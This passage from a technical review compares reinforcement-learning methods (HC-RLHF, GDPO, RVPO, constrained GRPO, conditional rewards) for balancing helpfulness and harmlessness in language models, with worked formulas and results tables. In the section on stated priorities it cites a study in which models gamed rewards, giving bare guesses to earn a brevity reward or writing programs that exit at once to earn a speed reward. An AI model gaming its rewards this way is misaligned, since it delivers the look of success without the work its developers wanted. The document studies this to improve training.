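The first condition is harder to meet. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection and that harmful prompts may become more common after release. The guarantee doesn't cover either change.

A policy that passes a test with δ = 0.1 does not necessarily have a 90% chance of being safe. If training produced only policies slightly above the threshold, about one in ten would pass, and all of those would be unsafe. If a developer trains ten such policies and tests each on fresh prompts, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes. Setting δ to 0.01 for each attempt reduces this to about 10%.

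The guarantee's most serious limitation is that it applies only to the cost model's scores. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on rankings, as they later did for LARA, so a score of zero has no fixed meaning and an average score below zero guarantees nothing about harm.

### Results on three models

The cost model scored at least 97% of HC-RLHF's responses below zero for each of the three models tested, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. GPT-4o-mini also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on 100 unseen prompts. The table shows the results for the two larger models, and Chittepu and colleagues report a similar trend for the smallest.

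| Model | Quality | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 |

The lead in helpfulness is too large to be chance. The lead in harmlessness is less certain, since two equally harmless models would produce a gap at least as large as Llama's about 6% of the time and at least as large as Qwen's about 10% of the time. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the pessimistic limit, because HC-RLHF used a different training algorithm, which has no critic and compares each response with another response to the same prompt. This difference may explain why a stricter limit came with more helpful answers. Running Safe RLHF with the same algorithm and a threshold of about −5 would be a fairer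 test.

To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on the smallest model with 1,000 training examples and τ = 0. Every policy passed the final test, and none exceeded the threshold on a large held-out set. Having no failures in 30 runs is evidence that the failure rate is below about 9.5%, just under the guarantee's 10% limit. But because no policy needed rejecting, the experiment doesn't show how well the final test catches unsafe ones.

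In another experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-3B once with each method at each of five thresholds: 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five on held-out data, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. These are single runs, but they show that training with a threshold does not guarantee that the finished policy meets it.

A developer can keep HC-RLHF's final test but replace the cost model with human labelers, who mark one response to each held-out prompt as harmful or not. The developer releases the policy only if the upper bound on the violation rate is below the chosen limit. For a limit of 1% at 95% confidence, the policy passes with no harmful responses in 300 prompts, or at most 12 in 2,000.

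## A single objective that penalizes variance across rewards

Reward-Variance Policy Optimization (RVPO), which replaces one step of GDPO, tries to prevent constraint neglect by making a low score on one goal count for more than a high score on another. Montero and colleagues at Apple released it in May 2026 and revised the paper that October.

### GDPO

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows with a small example that GRPO discards information when it standardizes the total of several scores. A policy writes two responses to a prompt, and each response can pass or fail two tests. If one response fails both tests, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other passes one test or both, so passing the second test does not increase the advantage.

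GDPO changes the order of the steps.

1. The program standardizes each score separately across the group.
2. It adds up each response's standardized scores.
3. It standardizes these sums across the whole batch.

Before the last step, the better response in the example now gets 0.71 for one pass and 1.41 for two. Ichihara and colleagues show for MO-GRPO that when rewards are standardized separately, K uncorrelated rewards each have a correlation of 1/√K with the sum. The last step keeps the updates from growing with the number of rewards, and some of the GDPO runs failed to converge without it.

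GDPO can still fail to distinguish between different responses. In another of the paper's examples, two of three responses pass only the first test and the third passes only the second test. Each response's standardized scores on the two tests are opposites and add up to zero, although Liu and colleagues claim that GDPO gives these responses non-zero advantages.

In their experiments, GDPO generally did better than GRPO. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. On the AIME competition problems, the GDPO model got 29.4% right and exceeded the limit on 6.5% of its answers, while the GRPO model got 23.1% right and exceeded it on 10.8%. Before this training, the model got 29.8% right but exceeded the limit on 91.5% of its answers.

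Weighting the goals was a poor way to set priorities. Keeping within the length limit is much easier to learn than mathematics, and halving the weight on length barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. A developer could use the same rule for safety, much as CGPO gives no reward to a response that fails a judge, but would need to set a cut-off on the safety score.

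### From the mean to a soft minimum

RVPO keeps GDPO's two standardizing steps and replaces the sum between them. If Z_j is a response's standardized score on goal j and there are M goals, the combined score is

−(1/k) × ln[(exp(−kZ_1) + exp(−kZ_2) + … + exp(−kZ_M)) / M]

Each exponential grows quickly as its score falls, so the lowest score has the most influence on the average of the exponentials. The logarithm and the factor −1/k convert the result back to the scale of the scores. Montero and colleagues call k the risk coefficient.

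A response with scores of 2 and −2 has the same mean as one with two scores of 0. With k = 1, the exponentials for the first response are 0.14 and 7.39. Their average is 3.76, whose logarithm is 1.33, so the combined score is −1.33. The second response gets a combined score of 0, so training favours it.

As k approaches 0, the formula becomes the ordinary mean, which is GDPO's rule apart from a constant factor that the batch step removes. As k goes to infinity, only the lowest score counts. In between, the combined score is at least the lowest score and at most ln(M)/k above it. With many goals, k must therefore be larger for a single failure to have much effect. The table shows the combined score of a response that scores −2 on one goal and 0 on all the others.

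| k | 2 goals | 17 goals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | −1.00 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 | −1.24 | −0.19 |
| 1 | −1.43 | −0.32 |
| 2 | −1.66 | −0.71 |
| 5 | −1.86 | −1.43 |
| infinity (minimum) | −2.00 | −2.00 |

The link to variance comes from an approximation. Let μ be the mean of the response's scores, and write each score as μ + δ_j. The combined score is then exactly

μ − (1/k) × ln(average of exp(−kδ_j))

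For small deviations, exp(−kδ) is close to 1 − kδ + k²δ²/2. The deviations average zero, so the average of the exponentials is about 1 + (k²/2) × variance. Since ln(1 + y) is close to y when y is small, the combined score is approximately

μ − (k/2) × variance

For scores of 0.5 and −0.5 with k = 1, the approximation gives −0.125 and the exact formula gives −0.120. For scores of 2 and −2, the approximation gives −2 instead of −1.33, so it overstates the penalty when scores are far apart.

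### Three kinds of variance

RVPO penalizes variance across the rewards a single response receives for different goals. Other methods use the variance across an ensemble of reward models for the same goal. This variance is large when the models disagree about a response, which means the score is uncertain. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports substantial disagreement between reward models trained independently on the same preference data, and proposes a training objective that accounts for this variance.

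Variance across outcomes measures how much the policy's results differ between responses. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) criticizes the usual objective for maximizing the expected return and ignoring the rest of the reward distribution. HC-RLHF's pessimistic limit, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation of cost to the average cost, also concerns variation across outcomes.

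One kind of variance can be low while another is high. If every response scores 9 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and all the reward models agree on those scores, the variance is zero across models and across outcomes but 16 across goals.

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, multiply each goal's weight by the standard deviation of that goal's scores across the responses in a group, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. They reason that a wider spread carries a stronger learning signal. MO-GRPO instead removes these differences in spread because they let one goal dominate.

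A little algebra shows what DVAO does. A standardized score times its standard deviation is the raw score minus the group's mean, so the DVAO advantage equals

(weighted total − its group mean) / weighted sum of the goals' standard deviations

GRPO divides the same numerator by the standard deviation of the total. DVAO therefore ranks the responses in a group in the same order as GRPO with a weighted sum, and a high score on one goal can still offset a low score on another. DVAO makes smaller updates than GRPO when the goals conflict.

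That difference seems to help. On mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with DVAO averaged 42.2% accuracy and kept within the length limit 99.9% of the time, compared with 39.0% and 96.4% for GRPO with a weighted sum. GDPO reached only 13.4% accuracy, but 38.8% without the batch step. This conflicts with Liu and colleagues' finding that the batch step makes training more stable, so GDPO's performance probably depends a good deal on the training setup.

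### How an explicit penalty can punish improvement

Montero and colleagues also tested a version that subtracts the variance directly:

μ − β × variance

Here β is the weight of the variance penalty, not the KL weight. β corresponds to k/2 in the approximation above. Montero and colleagues set β to 1 in their main HealthBench experiments.

Suppose one response scores 3 and 0.5 on two goals, and another scores 0.5 on both. The first is better on one goal and equal on the other, so it should rank higher. Its mean is 1.75 and its variance is 1.56, so subtracting the variance with β = 1 gives it 0.19, while the other response gets 0.5. The soft minimum ranks them correctly, giving 1.11 and 0.5 with k = 1, and 0.84 and 0.5 with k = 2, which is a fairer match for β = 1.

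Differentiating the explicit formula shows when this happens. Raising score Z_j by a small amount changes the combined score at a rate of

(1/M) × [1 − 2β × (Z_j − μ)]

This is negative when Z_j exceeds the response's mean by more than 1/(2β). With two goals, this happens when one score exceeds the other by more than 1/β. For example, if β = 1 and both scores start at 0.5, raising one score increases the combined score until the raised score reaches 1.5. Raising it further lowers the combined score, which drops below its starting value once the raised score passes 2.5.

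Training on many pass-or-fail criteria would often produce gaps this large. If only one response in a group of 16 meets a criterion, its standardized score on that criterion is 3.87, and the others get −0.26. With 16 more criteria on which every response scores 0, the explicit penalty gives −0.60 to the response that met the criterion and −0.02 to the others, so training would discourage the only response that got it right. The soft minimum with k = 2 gives them 0.03 and −0.02, respectively.

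The soft minimum can't reverse the order in this way, because its rate of change with respect to Z_j is always positive. The rate is exp(−kZ_j) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, and it can be very small. For the response with scores of 3 and 0.5, the rate for the higher score is only about 0.08 at k = 1.

### Uneven compared with the rest of the group

RVPO standardizes the scores first, so whether a response counts as uneven depends on the rest of its group. In the earlier example, response A scores 9 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and response B scores 5 on both. If these are the only two responses, their standardized scores are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the soft minimum gives them the same result. If the group also contains a second response with B's scores and a refusal that scores 1 for helpfulness and 9 for safety, B's standardized scores become (0, 0). At k = 1, B then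 gets 0, while A and the refusal both get −0.78, so in this group RVPO discourages needless refusal as strongly as harmful help.

The share of harmful responses in the group also matters. The table below compares a harmful response whose helpfulness is one standard deviation above average with a safe response whose helpfulness is one standard deviation below average. Each group has eight responses, and the safety score is pass or fail.

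| Harmful responses in the group | Response | Mean (GDPO) | Soft minimum, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | harmful, more helpful | −0.82 | −1.98 |
| 1 of 8 | safe, less helpful | −0.31 | −0.53 |
| 7 of 8 | harmful, more helpful | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 7 of 8 | safe, less helpful | 0.82 | −0.33 |

When harm is rare, the soft minimum penalizes it much more than the mean does. When seven of the eight responses are harmful, a harmful response has a standardized safety score of only −0.38, and the safe one has 2.65. The soft minimum largely ignores that high score, so it ranks the harmful response above the safe one, whereas the mean ranks them correctly. If all eight responses are harmful, neither rule makes the policy safer.

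These calculations suggest that RVPO is better suited to keeping a fairly safe policy safe than to making an unsafe one safe. Montero and colleagues' experiments don't test this, because none of them involves harmful requests.

### Results on HealthBench

In the main experiment, Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 20,000 medical prompts, each with its own list of 5 to 17 criteria for a good answer. GPT-4o-mini judged whether a response met each criterion, and each criterion counted as a separate goal. For RVPO, k rose steadily from 0.5 to 2 over 300 training steps. They tested the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions whose developers checked its scoring system against physicians' preferences.

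The May version of the paper reports one training run for each method and size. Each pair of figures below gives the score at the best of six checkpoints, followed by the score at the last one.

| Method | 3B parameters | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one overall mark from the judge | 0.154 / 0.072 | 0.193 / 0.193 | 0.234 / 0.234 |
| GRPO, weighted sum of the criteria | 0.190 / 0.053 | 0.221 / 0.102 | 0.236 / 0.000 |
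| GDPO | 0.192 / 0.117 | 0.198 / 0.026 | 0.215 / 0.000 |
| Lowest score only | 0.181 / 0.124 | 0.191 / 0.000 | 0.225 / 0.190 |
| Explicit penalty, β = 1 | 0.184 / 0.011 | 0.227 / 0.178 | 0.188 / 0.163 |
| RVPO | 0.189 / 0.147 | 0.230 / 0.204 | 0.261 / 0.236 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 0.009. At 3 billion parameters, RVPO's best checkpoint is no better than the best from GDPO or from GRPO with a weighted sum. At 7 billion, the explicit penalty does about as well as RVPO. RVPO has a clear lead only at 14 billion. That is also a fairer test than the one at 7 billion, because the researchers chose k and β on the 7-billion-parameter model.

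The margins of error account for the choice of test questions but not for chance differences between training runs, which can be large. The October revision addresses this by using five random seeds. At 14 billion parameters, RVPO scored 0.254 and GDPO 0.207, a lead of 0.047. RVPO's lead in the single run was 0.046, so luck in that run does not explain it.

RVPO's advantage at the last checkpoint is larger. GDPO's score dropped to zero or nearly zero in the two larger models, while RVPO's fell only a little. But GRPO with a single overall mark didn't decline at these sizes, and at 14 billion parameters its final score of 0.234 is nearly the same as RVPO's 0.236. A developer who can save and test checkpoints during training also has less need for a method that keeps its score until training ends.

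### Whether RVPO fixes constraint neglect

HealthBench scores answers on five qualities, and Montero and colleagues use the 7-billion-parameter models' results to argue that GDPO neglects the harder ones.

| Quality | GDPO | GRPO, weighted sum | RVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 47.0% | 48.5% | 45.1% |
| Following instructions | 32.5% | 33.3% | 30.1% |
| Accuracy | 30.0% | 31.5% | 33.3% |
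| Awareness of context | 18.3% | 21.1% | 21.2% |
| Completeness | 11.1% | 14.2% | 15.2% |

RVPO loses about two points on each of the two easiest qualities and gains three or four on each of the others, as expected from a soft minimum. But GRPO with a weighted sum, like GDPO, lets high scores offset low ones, and it beats GDPO on all five qualities, so offsetting can't be the only reason for GDPO's low scores. The five qualities are test categories, not the training goals, so they are only indirect evidence of which goals the policy neglected.

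The weights may explain part of GDPO's deficit. The dataset assigns larger weights to more important criteria, and in the main runs Montero and colleagues applied these weights before standardizing the scores. Standardizing cancels any constant factor, so the weights affected GRPO's weighted sum but had no effect in GDPO or RVPO.

This also matters when safety should take priority. Montero and colleagues acknowledge that RVPO favours whichever criteria are hardest for the policy, regardless of their stated importance, and suggest developing a weighted version. One simple option is to replace the factor 1/M in the formula with a weight for each goal. Doubling a goal's weight relative to the others then has the same effect as lowering its scores by 0.69/k, so such weights would hardly matter at a high k.

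### Tool calling and science

Montero and colleagues also trained models to call software tools, with one reward for choosing the right tool and parameters and a pass-or-fail reward for the format. With only these two goals, the main benefit of RVPO was that it learned the format faster than GDPO, which levelled off before reaching full compliance. Their final accuracy on a standard tool-calling test was about the same. Over five runs, both methods averaged 71.9% with 1.5 billion parameters. With 3 billion, GDPO averaged 80.7% and RVPO 80.4%, while the explicit penalty had the highest average, 81.4%, despite its theoretical flaw.

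The science benchmark was GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult questions. The margin of error was 6.5 percentage points, too large to tell the methods apart.

### Choosing k

RVPO replaces the weights on the goals with one setting, k, but the results depend heavily on how k is set. In the 7-billion-parameter medical runs, holding k at 5 gave the highest score at any checkpoint, 0.241, but the score had fallen to 0.095 by the end. When k rose from 0.5 to 2 during training, the score peaked at 0.230 and ended at 0.204. When k started at 1 instead of 0.5, the score ended at 0.000, although the same schedule worked in the science runs.

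Using only the lowest score was also unstable at this size. Montero and colleagues suggest that the policy oscillates as the lowest-scoring goal changes. They recommend a constant k of about 1 for a few fixed goals, and gradually increasing k from a low value when there are many goals or the number varies between prompts. The best k also depends on the group size and how much the goals conflict, so developers will probably need to tune it for each project.

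### Judge errors and running time

RVPO is sensitive to errors in any single score because the soft minimum gives the most influence to the lowest score, even when the judge got it wrong. Suppose a response is one standard deviation above average on four of five goals, but the judge wrongly fails it on the fifth, which the other 15 responses in the group pass. Its standardized score on the fifth goal is −3.87. The mean of its five scores is 0.03, so GDPO treats it as an average response. The soft minimum with k = 2 is −3.07, so RVPO strongly discourages a response that may be the best in the group.

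The danger is greatest when failures are rare, which is also when the soft minimum is most useful for safety. Before using RVPO, a developer should have people check a sample of responses that fail only one criterion. If many of these failures are the judge's mistakes, the developer needs a lower k or a better judge before including safety as one of the goals.

The soft minimum adds less than 1% to GDPO's running time. A full medical run took about two hours for the smallest model and eight for the largest on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Scoring each criterion separately adds more computation. Each training step used 96 prompts with 16 responses each, so 5 to 17 criteria required between 7,680 and 26,112 judge decisions per step, or between 2.3 and 7.8 million over 300 steps. GDPO requires just as many, but GRPO with one overall score requires only about 460,000.

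## Choosing between a constraint and a variance penalty

Montero and colleagues left a comparison of RVPO with constrained methods to future work, and nobody appears to have published one since they revised their paper in October 2026. The closest result comes from Girgis and colleagues, whose Constrained GRPO solved more school mathematics problems than GDPO, the method RVPO builds on. That advantage may not hold against RVPO, and the test did not involve harm. For now, the choice depends on how the two methods work and on separate experiments with each.

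### One response or many prompts

RVPO combines one response's scores on several goals, while an expected-cost constraint averages one goal over many prompts. RVPO makes it harder for helpfulness to offset a harmful passage in the same answer, but it doesn't measure how often the policy gives harmful answers. A constraint does measure this, but with λ, enough helpfulness can still offset harm in a single response.

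With a constraint, training raises or lowers λ by comparing the measured violation rate with a target. RVPO has no such target. It lowers a harmful response's score by an amount that depends only on that response's other scores and on the other responses to the same prompt.

### When every response in a group is harmful

If all eight responses in a group fail a pass-or-fail safety test, their standardized safety scores are all zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that identical rewards produce no reward-driven update in GRPO.

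Under RVPO, the eight responses then get different scores only if they differ in helpfulness. With two goals and k = 1, a response one standard deviation above the group's average helpfulness gets a combined score of 0.38, and a response one standard deviation below it gets −0.62, so training makes the more helpful of two harmful answers more likely.

Constrained GRPO's standardized cost is also zero in this group, but λ depends on the whole batch. Suppose 4 of 16 groups are entirely harmful and each of the other 12 contains two harmful responses out of eight. The batch's violation rate is 44%, so λ rises if the limit is 5%. A higher λ penalizes harm more strongly in the 12 mixed groups. It also weakens the update towards the more helpful harmful responses in the other four, because Constrained GRPO's weights add up to 1. At λ = 0.9, helpfulness has a weight of 0.1. Responses to those four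 prompts become safer only if the policy generalizes from the mixed groups.

Such groups are common when a model is unsafe. If a prompt draws a harmful response 90% of the time, all the responses are harmful in 43% of groups of eight and 19% of groups of 16. At 99%, the figures are 92% and 85%, so doubling the group size hardly helps.

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, avoided the problem by keeping only the 130 of 598 candidate prompts for which four sampled responses included both harmful and harmless ones. This made every prompt likely to be informative, but it excluded prompts that the model always answers harmfully. A graded safety score, which works with either method, is another remedy because it can still separate mild harm from severe harm when every response fails.

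Neither method helps much if there are few harmful prompts and the policy always fails on them. If these make up 3% of prompts and the policy answers the rest safely, its 3% failure rate meets a 5% limit, so λ falls, and RVPO has no differences in safety to act on within any group. Finding the problem requires a test that reports results by topic.

### When the model is already within the limit

Han fine-tuned a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters on requests that combine text and images, many of them designed to get help with harmful activities. A scoring model estimated the probability that each response was harmful, and λ rose or fell with the average. With a limit of 20%, λ peaked at 0.98 and returned to zero by step 53 of 80. This loose limit achieved almost nothing, as the finished model gave harmful responses to 12.0% of held-out prompts, compared with 12.2% for a model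 trained without a limit. Limits of 10% and 5% reduced the share to 7.6% and 6.5%. Each of these figures comes from a single run, and results varied a good deal between seeds. Three runs with the 10% limit ended at 7.6%, 5.1% and 9.8%.

RVPO can discourage harmful responses even when the violation rate is below a constraint's limit. Suppose responses are sampled in groups of eight, and one group in ten contains a single harmful response. The violation rate is 1.25%, so λ is zero under a 5% limit. If the harmful response is one standard deviation more helpful than average, constrained training makes it more likely, and the violation rate can rise to the limit. RVPO with k = 1 gives the same response a score of −1.98 and makes it less likely. A developer who wants as little harm as possible may therefore prefer RVPO, although a tighter limit would also help.

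The drawback of RVPO is that it has no threshold above which a response counts as safe enough. Suppose three responses score 9.8, 9.9 and 10 out of 10 for safety. Their standardized scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22, the same as if the original scores had been 2, 5 and 8. If the 9.8 response is also the most helpful, with a standardized helpfulness score of 1.22, its combined score at k = 1 is −0.61. It therefore ranks below a response with standardized scores of 0 on both goals, whose combined score is 0. Converting the safety score to pass or fail before standardizing prevents this, but reintroduces a threshold.

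*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in between, SA-MRPO. It standardizes each goal separately and multiplies the goal's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the share of the maximum score that the policy already achieves on average. With γ = 1, the weight for safety is multiplied by 0.05 if its score is at 95% of the maximum, and the weight for helpfulness by 0.40 if its score is at 60%, so training shifts toward the goal with more room to improve.

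SA-MRPO beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 mathematics comparisons, each based on one training run per method. However, SA-MRPO is a poor substitute for a safety limit. If a developer needs 99% of responses to be safe and only 97% are, its weight on safety is 0.03, whereas a constraint would still be raising λ. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not require the policy to preserve what it has already achieved.

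### What each method needs from the safety score

A constraint needs the average score to be accurate, while RVPO needs only useful differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. If a scorer rates every response 10 points too harmful, RVPO's standardized scores don't change, but the same error can ruin a training run that uses a constraint.

Han gives a formula for the damage. When λ settles between zero and its cap,

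true rate = limit − the scorer's average error

If the limit is 10% and the scorer overstates the rate by 3 percentage points, the policy has to keep the true rate at or below 7%. If the scorer overstates it by 16 points, the true rate would have to be −6% or lower, which is impossible, so λ keeps increasing.

This happened in Han's experiments, which also set a 10% limit on refusals of harmless requests. A scorer built on an open 4-billion-parameter model overstated refusals by 16 points. The multiplier on refusals reached 2.8, although the model was refusing only about 2% of harmless requests. That needless pressure against refusing worked against the limit on harm.

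Han distorted another scorer's probabilities without changing their order, to show that the problem came from the average and not the ranking. Raising the probabilities to the power of 0.3, which turns 5% into 41%, drove both multipliers to their cap of 10. Cubing them, which turns 50% into 12.5%, made the constraint inactive, and harm ended no lower than it did without a limit.

Correcting the scorer's probabilities takes little work. Han had a language model label about 200 training responses for each question put to the scorer, then fitted a curve to convert the raw probabilities into corrected ones. Han used the corrected values to set λ and the penalty, but kept the raw scores in the main reward. The table shows averages over three runs with 10% limits.

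| Training method | Harmful responses, held-out prompts |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no limit | 8.9% |
| Limit, rewards combined before standardizing, corrected scores | 10.2% |
| Limit, separate standardization, raw scores | 7.6% |
| Limit, separate standardization, corrected scores | 4.8% |

Combining the rewards before standardizing them made the limit useless. On a harmful prompt, the reward and the penalty both depend on the same harm score, so a higher λ only scales the total, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the scaling. Girgis and colleagues recommend standardizing them separately. Han's result matters more for safety than theirs because it involves harmful requests and uses a model as the scorer instead of programmed checks.

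The improvement carried over to HADES, a set of attacks absent from training, where harm fell from 28.9% with ordinary GRPO to 12.8% with the corrected version. Refusals of 100 held-out harmless requests rose from 1.3% to 4.0%. This is a single-author study of one small model, and a language-model agent wrote and ran the code. The judge that supplied the labels also scored the final test, which favours the corrected version. Using the same judge probably explains little of the gain, because labels from another judge worked nearly as well in a variant with a different advantage formula (6.6% harm against 6.1%).

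Random scoring errors harm RVPO more than they harm a constraint. A constraint averages them over the batch when it sets λ, whereas RVPO gives extra influence to a low score even if that score is wrong. Montero and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model by randomly flipping half of the judge's verdicts on one criterion. RVPO then gave that criterion 1.19 times an equal share of influence, compared with 2.10 times when only the lowest score counted. Across their tests with faulty verdicts, HealthBench scores changed by at most 0.008. This is reassuring when one criterion among 5 to 17 is bad, but a false failure has more influence when safety is one of only two goals.

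### Stated priorities

A constraint lets the developer directly prioritize reducing harm to the limit before improving helpfulness. RVPO puts more emphasis on whichever score is lowest, regardless of what the developer considers important.

Montero and colleagues tried to set priorities by multiplying each standardized score by a weight. In single runs with 7-billion-parameter models, the weights lowered RVPO's best HealthBench score from 0.230 to 0.201 or less, and its final score from 0.204 to 0.106 or less. The same weights raised GDPO's final score from 0.026 to 0.213. This limited evidence suggests that a developer with clear priorities does better with a weighted sum than with weighted RVPO.

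Equal treatment also causes problems when one goal is easier than another. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, describe models that learned to give a bare guess to earn a reward for brevity, or to write programs that exit at once to earn a reward for speed. When a brevity reward was added to the correctness reward, Qwen3-4B solved only 22.0% of mathematics problems within four attempts. It solved 58.1% when only correct answers could earn the brevity reward. Constrained methods also lost correctness in these experiments, so adding a constraint is not guaranteed to prevent the problem.

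The drift is provably inevitable in a simple model where the policy chooses between an easy goal, which always succeeds, and a hard one, which sometimes fails. If the rule for combining rewards treats both goals alike and gives reward for success on either one alone, the policy ends up pursuing the easy goal under idealized GRPO training, wherever it started.

The proof doesn't cover RVPO, which standardizes before combining, but the same model shows what RVPO would do. Suppose the hard goal succeeds 90% of the time, no response achieves both goals, and groups are large. The table gives the average combined score at k = 1.

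| Share of responses pursuing the hard goal | Score, hard goal | Score, easy goal |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.20 | −0.94 |
| 50% | −0.47 | −0.35 |

RVPO protects the hard goal when most responses already pursue it, but not when the policy is evenly split. Adding the standardized scores favours the easy goal in both rows. RVPO is therefore less prone than GDPO to drift towards the easy goal, provided that the starting policy mostly pursues the hard one.

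### Number of goals, settings and expense

RVPO has the clearest advantage when there are many goals. In Montero and colleagues' medical data, each prompt has its own list of criteria. A constraint would need a threshold for each criterion, and many criteria don't recur often enough for a meaningful average. But under RVPO, each added goal reduces safety's influence unless the developer also raises k.

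RVPO needs no threshold, λ or cost critic, but it still needs a safety score from a trained model or a judge. In the earlier memory budget, RVPO with a reward model and a safety model would take 154 GB, the same as GRPO with a cost model, so it saves memory only compared with PPO-Lagrangian. It can also reduce the labelling needed, because a safety model trained only on rankings is enough for RVPO training, though not for the final test.

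The setting that remains is k. Montero and colleagues suggest estimating it from a short pilot run as

k = 2 × average size of the lowest score / average variance across goals

For the medical runs, the formula gives about 4.4, close to the constant value of 5 that proved unstable. This is a rough scale, so the developer still has to test for stability.

A constraint has more settings, but it can save the developer from searching for the right weight. Han fixed the weight on harm at 2, the peak value of λ in the run with the 10% limit, and got 8.1% harm, close to the 7.6% with the limit itself. Fixing it at 1.42, where λ had settled, gave 12.0%, no better than no penalty. In theory the settled value should work, but a run of only 80 steps may also need λ's early peak. Chance could also explain part of the gap, since Han ran each fixed weight only once. With a different scorer, the weight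 of 2 gave 9.7% harm, compared with 7.1% for a limit with corrected scores, so the right weight may depend on the scorer.

### Putting a threshold inside the reward

Liu and colleagues describe a general form of the conditional reward they used for response length in GDPO. In this form, a reward is zero unless a more important score reaches a cut-off t. If that score measures safety, helpfulness counts only when the safety score reaches t.

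| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Plain sum | Conditional sum, t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| C, less harmful | 9 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| D, just passes | 9 | 4 | 13 | 13 |
| B, cautious | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Refusal | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Below the cut-off, helpfulness no longer makes up for harm. The rule also behaves better than RVPO or Constrained GRPO when every response in a group fails a pass-or-fail safety test. All the conditional sums are then zero, so training doesn't reinforce the most helpful of the harmful responses. If the safety score is graded instead, training favours the least harmful response. Since the rule applies to each response separately, a safe response can't offset a harmful one.

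The weak point is the jump at the cut-off, where an error of one point in C's safety score would change its total from 3 to 13. Like a constraint, the cut-off also needs a score with a fixed meaning. A refusal still scores as well as a cautious, useful answer, so harmless requests need a rule of their own. Han's main reward includes one, but it requires sorting the prompts into harmful and harmless first. On harmful requests, only the harm score counts. On harmless ones, 65% of the reward is for being useful and 35% for not refusing.

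The evidence for conditional rewards comes from goals other than safety. When Liu and colleagues used a length reward that didn't depend on correctness, lowering its weight had no consistent effect until the weight reached 0.25. Once they made the reward conditional on correctness, each reduction in weight led to more overlong answers, as intended. The results also depended on the advantage formula. On the AIME competition problems, the conditional reward raised GRPO's accuracy only from 50.2% to 53.3%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. With GDPO, accuracy rose by more and length by much less.

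Li and Woo's version, trust-anchored gating, also chooses which goal comes first. It trains the policy briefly on each goal alone and gives priority to the goal that changes the policy least, on the assumption that a large change is a sign of a shortcut. This could wrongly put helpfulness ahead of safety, because a policy trained on safety alone may start refusing requests, which is a large change. A developer who already knows that safety comes first should set the priority by hand.

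A stricter design sets the whole reward to zero after any violation. Girgis and colleagues tried this in their driving experiments by training directly on the benchmark's overall score, which follows the same rule. GRPO's score on real scenes fell to 0.612, below the starting model's 0.651, while Constrained GRPO reached 0.774. The researchers attribute the drop to the lack of any signal about how bad a failure was. But GRPO with fixed weights also fell below the starting model, so the strict rule can't be the only cause. Keeping the safety score graded below the cut-off, as in the table above, at least preserves information about how bad a failure was.

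### What developers disclose

Developers have published little detail about how they combine goals, and most accounts, including those for Kimi k1.5 and QwQ, describe a single total reward. Girgis and colleagues note that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method, can be seen as balancing helpfulness and harmlessness, but that in practice training reduces such goals to one reward. Li, Woo and colleagues call combining the goals an engineering choice that developers tune for each project.

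Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2's version of GRPO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. By Han's analysis, a multiplier on harm would then take full effect if the developers used one. But leaving out the division doesn't suit every task. When Liu and colleagues removed it in a tool-calling test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model never learned the required format.

Researchers at Meta, NVIDIA, Apple and Amazon have published alternatives to the plain sum, but these papers are weak evidence of what the companies use in their products. Accounts of how actual models were trained are too few and too old to show whether any leading developer in 2026 trains with an explicit limit on harm.

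### Matching the method to the use case

A developer can also combine the two methods. Constrained GRPO works with any main reward, so RVPO's soft minimum could combine the quality criteria while a separate λ limits harm. Adding quality criteria would not weaken the limit on harm, and the developer would not need a threshold for each quality criterion. This combination seems to be untested, and changes in k and λ could interfere with each other.

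| Use case | Method to try first | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Someone outside the project requires a maximum share of harmful answers | constraint on the violation rate | labels to correct the scorer, and a final test on new prompts |
| Helpfulness must never make up for harm | conditional reward, or RePO's penalty on each harmful response | a reliable cut-off and a score that separates degrees of harm |
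| Many quality criteria that vary between prompts | RVPO | a judge that rarely fails good answers, and saved checkpoints |
| Many quality criteria and a firm limit on harm | RVPO for quality, constraint for harm | a pilot run, since the combination is untested |
| Rankings of harm but no safe-or-harmful labels | RVPO, or a required margin over the reference model | labels for the final test |
| A model that often answers harmfully | supervised training on safe answers, then a constraint | enough prompts with both safe and harmful responses |
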